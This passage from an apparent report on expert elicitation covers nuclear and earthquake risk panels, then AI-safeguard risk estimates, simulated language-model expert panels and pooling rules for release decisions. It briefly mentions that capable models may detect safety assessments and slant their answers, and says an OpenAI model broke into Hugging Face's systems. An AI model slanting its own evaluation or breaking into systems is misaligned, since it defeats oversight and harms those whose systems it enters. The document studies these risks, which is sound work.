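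The commission's next major study, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, covered five American plants. Critics had attacked a 1987 draft for its use of experts, so the commission's team trained the experts, had them write down their reasons, and averaged their probability distributions with equal weights. The final ranges were very wide. At the Surry plant in Virginia, the 90% range for the yearly chance of core damage from faults inside the plant ran from about 7 to 130 in a million. For core damage from earthquakes, using one of two available hazard studies, it ran from 0.4 to 440 in a million.

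In the 1990s the commission joined European authorities in a series of studies on what would happen after a radioactive release. Aspinall describes their procedure as the NUREG-1150 method with many elements of Cooke's model added. Experts estimated quantities such as how far a plume would spread and how much of it would settle on the ground. Facilitators could write good seed questions about this because scientists had released harmless tracer gases and measured where they went. No similar experiment can test an expert's estimate of how often a reactor will release a plume.

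### Two studies of the same earthquakes

The other earthquake study gave quite different results for Surry. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), funded by the power companies, separately estimated how often damaging earthquakes would shake nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Livermore asked 11 experts where and how often earthquakes would start, and five how strongly the ground would shake. EPRI used six teams of earth scientists, who worked from shared data and met in workshops.

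NUREG-1150 reports results based on both studies for two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The table gives the chance that an earthquake would damage the core, per million years of operation:

| | Median, Livermore | Median, EPRI | Mean, Livermore | Mean, EPRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry | 15 | 6.1 | 120 | 25 |
| Peach Bottom | 4.4 | 0.7 | 77 | 3.1 |

At Peach Bottom, Livermore's mean is about 25 times EPRI's, and its median is about six times EPRI's. At Surry, the mean is about five times as high and the median about two and a half times. The larger gaps between the means suggest that much of the disagreement came from the extremes of Livermore's distributions.

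Many engineers blamed the gap on one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, known as Expert 5, whose preferred model predicted much stronger shaking than the others'. Expert 5 seems to have caused much of the gap between the means, but not all of it. The medians also differ, and a single expert with a fifth of the weight usually can't move a median that far. The two studies also treated small earthquakes differently, and the Livermore experts who estimated how often earthquakes would occur gave very wide ranges. When Livermore went back to its experts in the early 1990s, it revised its questions about both earthquake rates and ground motion, and its mean estimates fell much closer to EPRI's.

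Livermore's revision doesn't prove that Expert 5 was wrong. Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, and seismologists had very few recordings of strong shaking there. Aspinall suggested using Cooke's method to decide how much influence Expert 5 should have. Its seed questions could have shown whether Expert 5 was well calibrated about small earthquakes. But the dispute was about how to extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones, and there was almost no data to test that.

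### The SSHAC process

The commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI asked a committee of seven specialists, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to recommend a better procedure. The committee, chaired by Robert Budnitz, reported in 1997. It concluded that the trouble had come mostly from how the studies handled their experts, and much less from earth science.

SSHAC gives people separate roles. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator judges how well the evidence supports each model, including ones the evaluator dislikes. An integrator combines these evaluations into a single probability distribution and has to defend it. Under SSHAC, Expert 5 could have presented the high-shaking model as a proponent, and the evaluators could have questioned its data and assumptions before deciding how much probability it deserved. In Livermore's original study, the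 model got its share of the weight because its author was one of five people on the panel.

The final distribution should represent the "center, body, and range" of what the informed technical community would believe if all its members had studied the evidence. The center is roughly the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range includes unusual but defensible views. No one can poll this community, because most of its members have not studied the evidence. Later guidance from the commission therefore refers to technically defensible interpretations, which shifts the focus to what specialists could justify rather than what they would believe.

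A SSHAC study can take place at any of four levels:

- At level 1, a small team reviews the published literature and makes the judgments itself.
- At level 2, the team also contacts the people who developed the competing models.
- At level 3, it brings those people together in workshops, where they challenge one another in front of the team.
- At level 4, a panel of evaluators each produce their own assessment, and a facilitator combines them.

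At the higher SSHAC levels, a peer review panel follows the work from the beginning and checks the procedure as well as the science. SSHAC calls this participatory review. It lets the panel object to a poor choice of experts before the team has spent years on the results.

SSHAC prefers to have an integrator judge how to weight the experts, rather than use a formula based on seed questions. The integrator tries to create conditions in which equal weights make sense, with evaluators who have seen the same evidence and understood one another's arguments, but may depart from equal weights if someone refuses to act as an evaluator. This approach suits fields where good seed questions are scarce, but it gives the integrator a great deal of influence and includes no scoring that would reveal whether the integrator is overconfident.

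A level 4 study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste, shows that a careful process can still produce an implausible number. The planners needed estimates for events with a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year. At that probability, the study's results implied shaking with more than ten times the acceleration of gravity. Scientists later concluded that this figure was far too high, based on the strength of the local rock and the survival of fragile formations that such shaking would have destroyed. The experts' distributions may have been sensible for ordinary earthquakes, but their upper tails had no physical limit.

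Regulators still trust the process. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the commission required American nuclear plants to reassess their earthquake risk, and plants in the central and eastern states used a level 3 study of where earthquakes start. This time the utilities and the regulator used the same estimates, which solved the political problem of the 1980s but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

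### What these methods have proven

Some uses of expert panels can fairly be called "proven" because people have compared the estimates with reality many times. The cross-validation studies found that experts who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others, and Montserrat's panels usually beat an uninformed baseline on forecasts up to a year ahead. Nobody has made such comparisons for the yearly probability of a meltdown, or for the 0.02% chance of 50 deaths on Montserrat if everyone moved to the far north.

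Good performance on seed questions can also create false confidence in the answers to target questions. Aspinall describes a panel on XMRV, a virus that some researchers had linked to chronic fatigue syndrome. The facilitator scored an international group of experts on 15 seed questions, then weighted their answers about the virus. The pooled estimate was that 1 in 279 American adults carried it, which would be more than 800,000 people. Other scientists then established that XMRV was a laboratory contaminant, which discredited the evidence that it infected people. The experts had given ranges from 1 in 12 to 1 in 305,500, and the "1 in" format did not allow them to answer zero. Better weights could not have corrected the estimate, because every question was based on the assumption that the virus was spreading.

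Official bodies have also varied in whether they accept expert judgment. After the 1991 Gulf War, Kuwait claimed compensation for deaths caused by pollution, based on estimates from a panel of six experts. Their best estimates ranged from 13 to 2,874 deaths. Weighting the experts equally gave 82 deaths, with a 90% range of 18 to 400, while weighting them by performance gave 35, with a range of 16 to 54. The United Nations commission that judged the claim rejected this form of evidence as "not actual data".

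Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, argue more broadly against using experts to measure the risk of major accidents. They accept that an engineer who understands the mechanism can predict how a loaded bridge will behave. But people become good at forecasting through practice and feedback, and those who estimate rare disasters get almost none. Some safety standards require failure rates so low that no one could observe enough operation to confirm them. In their view, an expert who says a system meets such a standard is really endorsing its design.

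They also complain that elaborate methods make weak estimates look strong. Averaging several people's answers usually helps, but they found no evidence that fuzzy logic, neural networks or similar techniques make risk estimates more accurate. An organisation that pays for such an exercise may become more confident without learning anything. They conclude that experts should describe the sources of risk and the quality of the evidence, and that people should not treat expert estimates as "truth-engines".

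Cooke's reply to Bolger and Rowe, reported by Rae and Alexander, answers part of this criticism. Performance weights are meant to reward calibration rather than accurate best guesses, and Cooke sees no reason why good calibration should disappear on the target questions. Rae and Alexander treat the dispute as unresolved, and most of their evidence against complicated formulas concerns other methods. Cross-validation has since given Cooke's method more support than fuzzy logic has ever had, but only for questions like the seed questions, and questions about a meltdown or a bioweapon attack are not much like those.

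Decision-makers also have a practical reason to want numbers. When the British government had to decide whether people could stay on Montserrat, a description of the hazards alone would have left each official to guess privately how large they were. With numerical estimates, people could at least inspect the guesses and compare the options. For example, moving people out of the most dangerous area would greatly reduce the chance of deaths even if every probability in the model were three times too high. Such comparisons are often more reliable than the absolute figures because many errors affect both options equally.

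Rae and Alexander are right about estimates that claim to measure the total risk of a rare catastrophe, but their conclusion is too strong for estimates that people can check or that mainly compare options. A panel can present both kinds in one document if it labels them. However, readers may see a good record on the estimates that can be checked and trust the estimates of catastrophic risk just as much.

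### How AI safeguards differ

Panels on AI safeguards would work under conditions that are better in one way and worse in several others:

| | Montserrat | Nuclear plants | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | The physics is fixed, though activity changes | The physics is fixed, and plants change slowly | New models and filters arrive every few months |
| Feedback | Forecasts resolve within about a year | Frequent for parts, very rare for meltdowns | Within weeks for jailbreaks, very rare for catastrophes |
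| Who decides | Governments | A public regulator | Usually the company that built the model |
| Opponents | None | Accident studies usually leave out sabotage | Attackers look for ways round each safeguard |

AI companies have an advantage over volcano observatories because they can get feedback on forecasts faster. Montserrat's scientists took well over a decade to collect 110 forecasts they could check. A company that asked its reviewers 20 questions about jailbreaks, filter errors and banned accounts at every release could pass that number in two or three years.

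Aspinall and Wadge consider each risk assessment valid only until the next significant event at the volcano, because such an event changes the conditions under which the experts made their judgments. A panel on AI safeguards could adopt the same rule and list the events that would cancel its estimates, such as a new model version, a new type of jailbreak or the theft of the model. At the current pace of releases, these estimates would go out of date faster than those for a volcano, and some would expire before anyone could check them.

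Neither field has solved the problem of attackers, who adapt to safeguards. A volcano does not react to forecasts or exclusion zones, but a criminal who learns that a company has blocked one route will try another, so last year's failure rate may be a poor guide to next year's. WASH-1400 left out sabotage, partly because its team had no good way to estimate its likelihood. The nuclear record is therefore most relevant to accidental failures, such as a monitoring system that stops working, and much less useful for assessing deliberate misuse.

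Montserrat's committee published its full technical reports within a few weeks of each meeting, so outsiders could examine its reasoning. Such openness is harder for an AI company, because publishing its reviewers' detailed reasons might show criminals which filter to attack first. The company could instead publish the questions, the estimates and the reviewers' scores, and share the sensitive reasoning only with a government body or an outside review panel.

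The remaining difference is who receives the answer. The British government, which had no product to sell, appointed Montserrat's committee and kept it separate from the observatory's daily work. An AI company that appoints its own panel has a direct interest in a low estimate of risk. In the earthquake dispute, the study funded by the power companies found less risk at both plants than the regulator's study did. This may not have been bias, since Livermore later lowered its own figures. But the regulator learned of the disagreement only because it had paid for a second study, and its demand for an explanation led to better methods. A government could likewise commission a second panel to answer an AI company's questions independently.

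## What expert panels on AI risk have found so far

The survey in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, is the closest anyone has come to judging AI safeguards with an expert panel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It then asked how this probability would change if AI gained certain abilities, and if companies and governments took certain precautions.

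### Epidemic risk with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the results. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one or the other. They considered 13 possible AI capabilities. The table gives the median expert's answers for two of them:

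| What the experts assumed | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

On these medians, the precautions remove about 89% of the risk that AI adds (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI's capabilities.

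The 0.4% figure assumes that developers keep the most advanced models closed, so that nobody can download one and strip out its refusal training, and that they add protection against jailbreaks. It also assumes that major economies require companies that make synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Because the figure covers all these precautions together, it doesn't show what the model safeguards would achieve alone. A single developer controls only its own safeguards, so a company deciding on a release would need an estimate for its own filters, with their measured error rates and whatever DNA screening exists at the time.

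The institute's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median, which is much narrower than the range of answers. In a group of 46, such an interval usually covers only about the middle 14 answers, so it shows little about how far the 16 lowest and 16 highest answers spread. The institute's later survey of 77 people gives a better idea of the spread: the middle half of the answers to a similar question ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the experts in the first survey disagreed as much, a company could learn little from the 0.4% median. It could learn more from how each expert's estimate changed with safeguards, because experts who start at 0.01% and 1% may still agree that safeguards remove most of the added risk.

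The institute took medians and did not weight respondents by their answers to seed questions, but the answer to one of its own questions could soon be checked. The median respondent expected AI to match the top virology team only after 2030. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In the laboratory trial, a later panel erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how much models would help novices. The two panels were different, but both errors would make sense if experts underestimate how soon AI will pass a test and overestimate what passing it means in practice.

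The later survey also casts doubt on the 1.5% figure. Taken literally, the first panel's answers imply that the median risk became 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. But when the institute questioned the 77 people, months after o3 had passed that mark, their median was 0.3%. The event's definition had changed slightly, and some people may not have known about o3. People may also find a capability more alarming when it is hypothetical than after it arrives and no epidemic follows. A company that relies on an estimate of what the risk would be if its model had a certain capability should therefore ask its reviewers again once the model has it.

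*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers with a simple model of attacks by lone individuals, based on historical cases, expert elicitation and the frequency of comparable events. The model assumes that AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave similar medians, with high uncertainty. This is weak confirmation, because people tend to stay close to a number they have just read, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run this survey too.

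### The malware pilot

The cyber studies covered narrower questions. The pilot that Murray and colleagues published in March 2025 used a scenario in which a criminal group has tricked its way into a large American company with targeted emails and now needs working malware. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success at this step without AI. The panel estimated how much an AI model would raise that chance.

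As in the later risk models, the experts imagined AI models of increasing ability, each defined by the hardest test task it could solve. The five tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking contests, and had taken the fastest human team between seven minutes and five and a half hours. The panel followed the IDEA steps.

Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven finished. Two had misread the question and were excluded, which left five people's answers for the harder tasks. The panel thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all the tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

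Most of the width of that last range came from a disagreement between two groups. The researchers had split the panel to keep the discussions manageable, and published everyone's estimates. These are the answers for a task that took the fastest human team about four hours:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% (average 52%) | 55%, 60%, 60% (average 58%) |
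| Group B | 32%, 35% (average 34%) | 33%, 33% (average 33%) |

Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but widened the gap between the groups from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them greatly. Group B argued, in effect, that a contest task is a tidy, isolated puzzle, while real malware has to cope with many connected problems at once. Both arguments are reasonable, but each group heard mainly one of them. If the researchers had recruited only one group, they would have reported a much narrower range and missed the main disagreement. A facilitator who splits a panel should therefore share each group's reasons with the other before collecting final estimates.

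The experts also had to fill gaps in the question. They asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model solved the task every time or only once. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

In the pilot, as in the later risk models, the experts assumed that the criminals had full access to the model, which leaves out the number that matters most for a decision about safeguards. If *a* is the share of groups that get past the safeguards, *p* is the chance of success with full access, and groups that are blocked do as well as they would without AI, then

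chance of success = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × 25%

If safeguards stop nine groups in ten, Group A's 58% gives an overall chance of 28.3% and Group B's 33% gives 25.8%, so the gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 2.5. When safeguards are strong, a company therefore gains more from a good estimate of *a* than from settling what the model could do without safeguards. Red-team results and seed questions can help with estimating *a*, but Murray and colleagues' panel did not estimate it.

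### Fifty estimates from each expert

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from one step to nine complete attack scenarios, ranging from amateur email fraud to state espionage. Human experts worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part.

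The experts estimated each of the ransomware model's ten factors for five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates per person. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, so an expert gave 200 numbers, along with reasons, in each of two rounds. The researchers report that this takes weeks or months of an expert's time, so a company would have to run such an exercise well before it finished an AI model. The estimates would stop being useful once AI models could solve every task in the benchmark.

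The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This disagreement also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. It may be partly an artefact, since probabilities are capped at 100% while a count of attackers has no upper limit. But the model multiplies everything else by these quantities, so the final figure depends heavily on the estimates the panel agreed on least. The average total was higher than three-quarters of the simulated results because a few very high estimates pulled it up.

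Neither cyber study scored its experts on seed questions, and both gave every expert equal weight. In the larger study, Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' opinions. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This check is a poor substitute for seed questions, because an expert who confidently disagreed with the group and was right would fail it. The researchers acknowledge that all the experts could be far from the truth.

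Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, implying that AI hinders the criminals, and another gave identical answers for every level of AI ability. Seed questions would have been hard to arrange but possible. For example, experts could have estimated how often small firms pay a ransom, and their answers could have been checked against an insurer's unpublished figures.

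In the models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that other experts could point to the ones they dispute. For a release decision, comparing the steps of an attack is probably more useful than looking at the totals. In the models, for instance, AI helps most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage, so a company might test its filters on those steps first.

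### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five fictional cybersecurity experts and had it answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues describe four tests of these simulated experts in their companion paper on methods. The first three checked whether the simulated experts could tell from a description how long a hacking task took people, whether they expected more harm from more capable AI, and whether their estimates moved in the right direction when the attackers or defenders became stronger. The fourth compared them with human groups. Such tests can expose nonsense, but a panel could pass the first three and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

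On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying three factors that are each 70% lower gives a total that is 97% lower (0.3³ = 0.027), which helps to explain why the human panel's estimate of the added risk was sometimes more than ten times as high. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI. Where the two panels differed, the human experts may have been wrong.

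In early 2025, Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel made up entirely of language models to estimate how likely the claims in a safety case are to be true. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with job descriptions such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates for up to five rounds and received a summary after each. The process stopped early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

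The researchers tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions posted on the forecasting site Metaculus after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who could sometimes draw on more than six months of additional news. That is a good result for a small model. However, the panel's probabilities were less extreme, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The questions covered general news, so the test provides little evidence about whether the panel could judge a company's emergency shutdown procedure.

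Barrett and colleagues gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds. Unlike Cooke's weights, this rule gives the most influence to a copy that repeats the same bad estimate five times. The copies tended to disagree more on the questions they got wrong (p = 0.053), so disagreement was a useful warning. The stopping rule can remove that warning, because it repeats rounds to seek consensus.

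### How well Scalable Delphi did

The most thorough validation is in *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). Each panel has five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and another language model acts as facilitator. Since nobody can observe the true risk, Lorenz and Fritz set conditions for a reliable estimator. It should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and its estimates should improve when it gets relevant evidence.

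To test the panels on questions with known answers, the researchers used three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the others, and asked it to estimate the missing one. Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other scores was off by 12 to 20. The correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

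The panels relied mostly on the identity of the system they were judging. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. Restoring only the systems' names recovered most of the correlation. The panels evidently had information about which AI models are strong, and could use it to place a missing score among the others. That skill is very different from estimating how many criminals will get past a filter. The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their ranges of plausible values contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

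Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the malware pilot with language models. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 points on average and Opus 4.1's by 13, while the two human groups differed from each other by 17. A model should not be expected to agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other. GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to Group A's than to the other group's, but this is not evidence that Group A was right, since the disagreement between the groups is unresolved.

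They also repeated the ransomware study, and their panels again came close to the human medians on probabilities but diverged on quantities. Opus 4.1 expected a larger increase than the human experts when the imagined AI was very capable, whereas in the original study Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given much lower figures than the humans. So the error has no fixed direction that a facilitator could correct for. For a third study, about melting ice sheets, both panels' medians for sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about half the human experts' median (65 millimetres against 120).

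### Applying Cooke's idea to language models

Human experts rarely have time for more than 20 seed questions, but a language model can answer thousands. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used this to weight models by their performance. They took multiple-choice questions from two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, and had each model give a probability for every option. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seed questions and the rest as targets.

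Their formula is simpler than Cooke's. With its standard setting, a model's weight in a subject is proportional to

exp(average of ln *q*)

where *q* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This is the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that typically gives the right answer 80% gets twice the weight of one that gives it 40%, and one confident mistake can lower the weight considerably. The resulting weights are much milder than those of the classical model.

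Weighting made little difference on MMLU with three strong models. With seven models of mixed quality on MMLU-Pro, the weighted answers were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.8% for equal weights. The best single model did about as well (88.0%), but it was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 3.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for the weighted panel. Weighting also protected the panel when Zheng and Zhang added fake members that answered at random or were confidently wrong.

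The study included no questions about risk. A facilitator could test such questions using a company's unpublished red-team results and records of filter errors, which a model is less likely to have seen in its training data. For now, the study mainly supports using weights when panel members differ a lot in quality. Research on human panels suggests the same.

### Errors that panel members share

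In Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 22 experts at a workshop compared domain experts, superforecasters and language models as sources of estimates. They rated domain experts as the most valid source, but people who understand both AI and, say, virology are very scarce. They left open whether superforecasters can handle highly technical questions. On language models they were divided. Some objected that the approach was new and unproven, yet there was also a strong wish to find out whether it works, because human panels are so slow and expensive. (Several of the report's authors, including Murray, had worked on the cyber risk models.)

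One objection is that copies of the same model make the same mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz measured this on the ransomware questions. Fictional experts with different job descriptions, run on the same model, gave answers that differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same fictional expert run on two different models differed by 4.8. After the panel had seen a summary of its answers, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. Changing the job description therefore changed the answers much less than changing the model did. If the errors of any two copies had a correlation of 0.9, averaging 50 copies would still leave 90% of a single copy's error variance.

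Using models from several developers should help, but may not remove a bias the models share. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Llama, Claude and Gemini rated the risk in 18 questions about organisations' security. All five followed roughly the same pattern as senior human specialists, but their average ratings were consistently lower. The paper describes this as underestimation, which assumes that the specialists were right. Whether or not they were, averaging the ratings would not have removed the difference, because the models from all five companies differed from the specialists in the same direction. On a panel judging safeguards, a shared tendency towards low risk ratings would be more dangerous than one towards high ratings.

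Human experts also share errors, as the virology forecasts show, but a facilitator can recruit people with different training and experience, while the leading language models were probably trained on much of the same text. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging a panel's uncertainty by its first-round answers and by the disagreement between different models, because the spread of the final answers is misleadingly small.

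### Targets that nobody can observe

Panels of language models, like human panels, may do well on questions with known answers but still be unable to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues point out that people usually validate a risk model by comparing it with past events, but that these models are built to prevent the events that would test them.

The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of a risk model instead. If a trial measures how much an AI model helps novice hackers, researchers can compare the result with the panel's estimate for that step before adding the estimate to the risk model. They can also vary each estimate to see which ones affect the total. For example, if doubling the number of attackers doesn't change a conclusion, researchers don't need a precise estimate of that number.

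Participants also warned that many current risk models may give only lower bounds, because they include only some of the ways in which harm could happen. In the cyber studies, a total from nine scenarios could help a company compare two safeguards, but a low total would not show that an AI model is safe to release. Most risk models also treat their factors as independent. However, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the steps are likely to become easier together. The number of possible links grows quickly as factors are added, and the ransomware model's ten factors form 45 pairs.

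Jackson and colleagues think much of the demand for expert panels comes from poor tests. Experts have to guess what a benchmark score means for crime because the benchmark measures something else. With better tests, such as trials with real participants on realistic networks, experts would have less to guess, and Groups A and B might have argued about data instead.

### Models judging models like themselves

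A language model that estimates the risk from another language model may share its weaknesses. If both misclassify the same dangerous requests as harmless, the model estimating the risk will approve a filter that lets those requests through. Jackson and colleagues call this problem circularity, and add that more capable models may detect when they are part of a safety assessment and slant their answers. They present this as a reason for research and human oversight, and don't think it rules out using language models altogether.

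The problem is worse when a company uses its own model to judge its own safeguards. The company could run the panel many times with different wording and report the most reassuring result. An outside facilitator could prevent this by fixing the questions, the models and the number of runs in advance. The facilitator might also want to hide whose safeguards the panel is judging, but Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest this could make the panel less accurate. Their panels lost most of their accuracy when they didn't know which system they were assessing.

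Policymakers might not accept a panel of language models even if it were accurate. Workshop participants expected them to trust human experts more, regardless of their forecasting records. This preference is partly prejudice, but it is also partly reasonable, because the public can question a human reviewer about her reasons and hold her responsible for a careless estimate.

The evidence supports using language models to prepare a human panel more than to replace one. In the ransomware study, the background sheet said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000. The experts were supposed to start from $550,000, but in each of Lorenz and Fritz's two panels, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. When the researchers restated the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median, but Opus 4.1's still rose to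 1.7 times the human median for the most capable AI. A facilitator who tests draft questions on several language models can find ambiguities like this in an afternoon, before asking nine people for 50 estimates each.

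## From a pooled estimate to a decision to deploy

A panel's estimate leads to a decision only when someone compares it with a limit. The reviewers estimate the probability of a defined harm. Before seeing any estimates, the person accountable for the release sets the risk tolerance, the highest probability of that harm she will accept. The reviewers' expertise gives them no authority to set the tolerance. If she adjusted their estimates, she would be doing their job with less knowledge and a stronger stake in the result.

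Touzet and colleagues sketch the same division of labour for a whole industry. Developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and a regulator compares the results with a tolerance fixed in advance. They leave the level of the tolerance to policymakers. They found that all five industries they surveyed, from nuclear power to finance, combine probabilities with firm requirements that don't depend on anyone's estimate. An AI company could require that monitoring always runs when a model can act on its own. That rule would have covered the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems, even if the company's experts had judged its risk to be small.

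### Four pooling rules and two decisions

Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance per year that criminals use its new model in a cyberattack costing $1 billion or more. After discussion, reviewer A puts the probability at 0.1%, B at 5% and C at 0.5%. Based on their answers to the seed questions, A gets 46% of the performance weight, B gets none and C gets 54%.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result | Decision | Answer from B that would take the result to 1% |
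|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1 + 0.5 + 5)/3 | 1.87% | No-go | 2.4% |
| Median | Middle value | 0.5% | Go | None |
| Geometric mean | Cube root of 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 | 0.63% | Go | 20% |
| Performance-weighted mean | 0.46 × 0.1 + 0.54 × 0.5 | 0.32% | Go | None |

The choice of rule can decide the outcome whenever the tolerance is between 0.32% and 1.87%, so the company has to commit to the rule before anyone gives an estimate.

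The arithmetic mean is the best pooled estimate to compare with a risk tolerance if the company has no good reason to trust one reviewer over another. If there were 1,000 releases like this one, and each reviewer's estimate were correct for a third of them, about 19 would lead to a billion-dollar attack within a year, when the tolerance allows 10. However, one reviewer can dominate the mean. Here B's answer makes up 89% of the total, and B may have misread the question.

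The geometric mean makes sense if the reviewers are all estimating the same thing and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But B may disagree with the others about how the safeguards work, in which case the true figure is probably near B's estimate or near theirs, rather than in between. The geometric mean also falls to zero if any reviewer answers zero. The median protects against typing errors and misunderstandings, but it would stay at 0.5% even if B were certain of disaster.

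The size of the panel also affects the decision. If the company had recruited five more reviewers whose answers averaged 0.3%, as A's and C's do, the arithmetic mean would have been 0.89% and the decision would have been to deploy.

### Whether to give the alarmed reviewer no weight

B did badly on the seed questions, and all three reviewers had agreed to the scoring beforehand. If the company restores B's weight because B's answer is frightening, it can do the same for a reassuring reviewer next time, and the agreed scoring no longer limits its choices. Counting B equally also lets one person with a poor record block a release.

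However, B has been overconfident rather than alarmist. The true values fell above B's ranges about as often as below them, and B gave the most reassuring estimate of the three for how long testers would need to find a jailbreak. So the 5% is unreliable, but it could as easily be too low as too high. The seed questions also covered topics such as filter errors, which are very different from a billion-dollar attack. As in the dispute over Expert 5's earthquake model, the disagreement is about how to extrapolate beyond the data, and the scores can't show who is right.

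B would need about 15% of the weight to change the outcome, if A and C keep their relative shares. If the facilitator dropped the cut-off and treated the 20 seed questions as only ten independent ones, B would get about 6%, and the pooled estimate would be 0.64%, still under the limit. But a decision-maker who thinks there is a one in five chance that B is right should still hold the model back, because that is more than 15%.

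Equal weights are easier to defend for an event so unlike the seed questions, and in this example they lead to a no-go decision. Someone should answer B's reasons in writing whichever rule the company has chosen. If B says that an old jailbreak also defeats the new classifier, an engineer can check that in an afternoon, and B's calibration score doesn't affect the result.

### Finding what the reviewers disagree about

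If the reviewers still disagree after another round of discussion, the facilitator should give the decision-maker all three estimates, the reasons for them and the result under each pooling rule.

She can then look for the source of the split by asking each reviewer to divide the estimate into steps:

| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the model | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| It gets past the safeguards | 1% | 5% | 40% |
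| The attack then costs at least $1 billion | 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Annual probability | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

The reviewers nearly agree about the criminals and the damage. If all three used C's 5% for getting past the safeguards, their totals would range from 0.5% to 0.63% instead of 0.1% to 5%. The company should therefore spend its time on the safeguards step, for example by hiring professional testers to imitate a criminal group for three weeks and see whether they get through.

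### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. To estimate how much it is worth, the decision-maker can reduce the experts' disagreement to two possibilities. Either the safeguards are weak and the annual risk is 5%, as B thinks, or they are strong and the risk is 0.3%, the average of A's and C's answers. If the three experts are weighted equally, the chance that the safeguards are weak is one in three.

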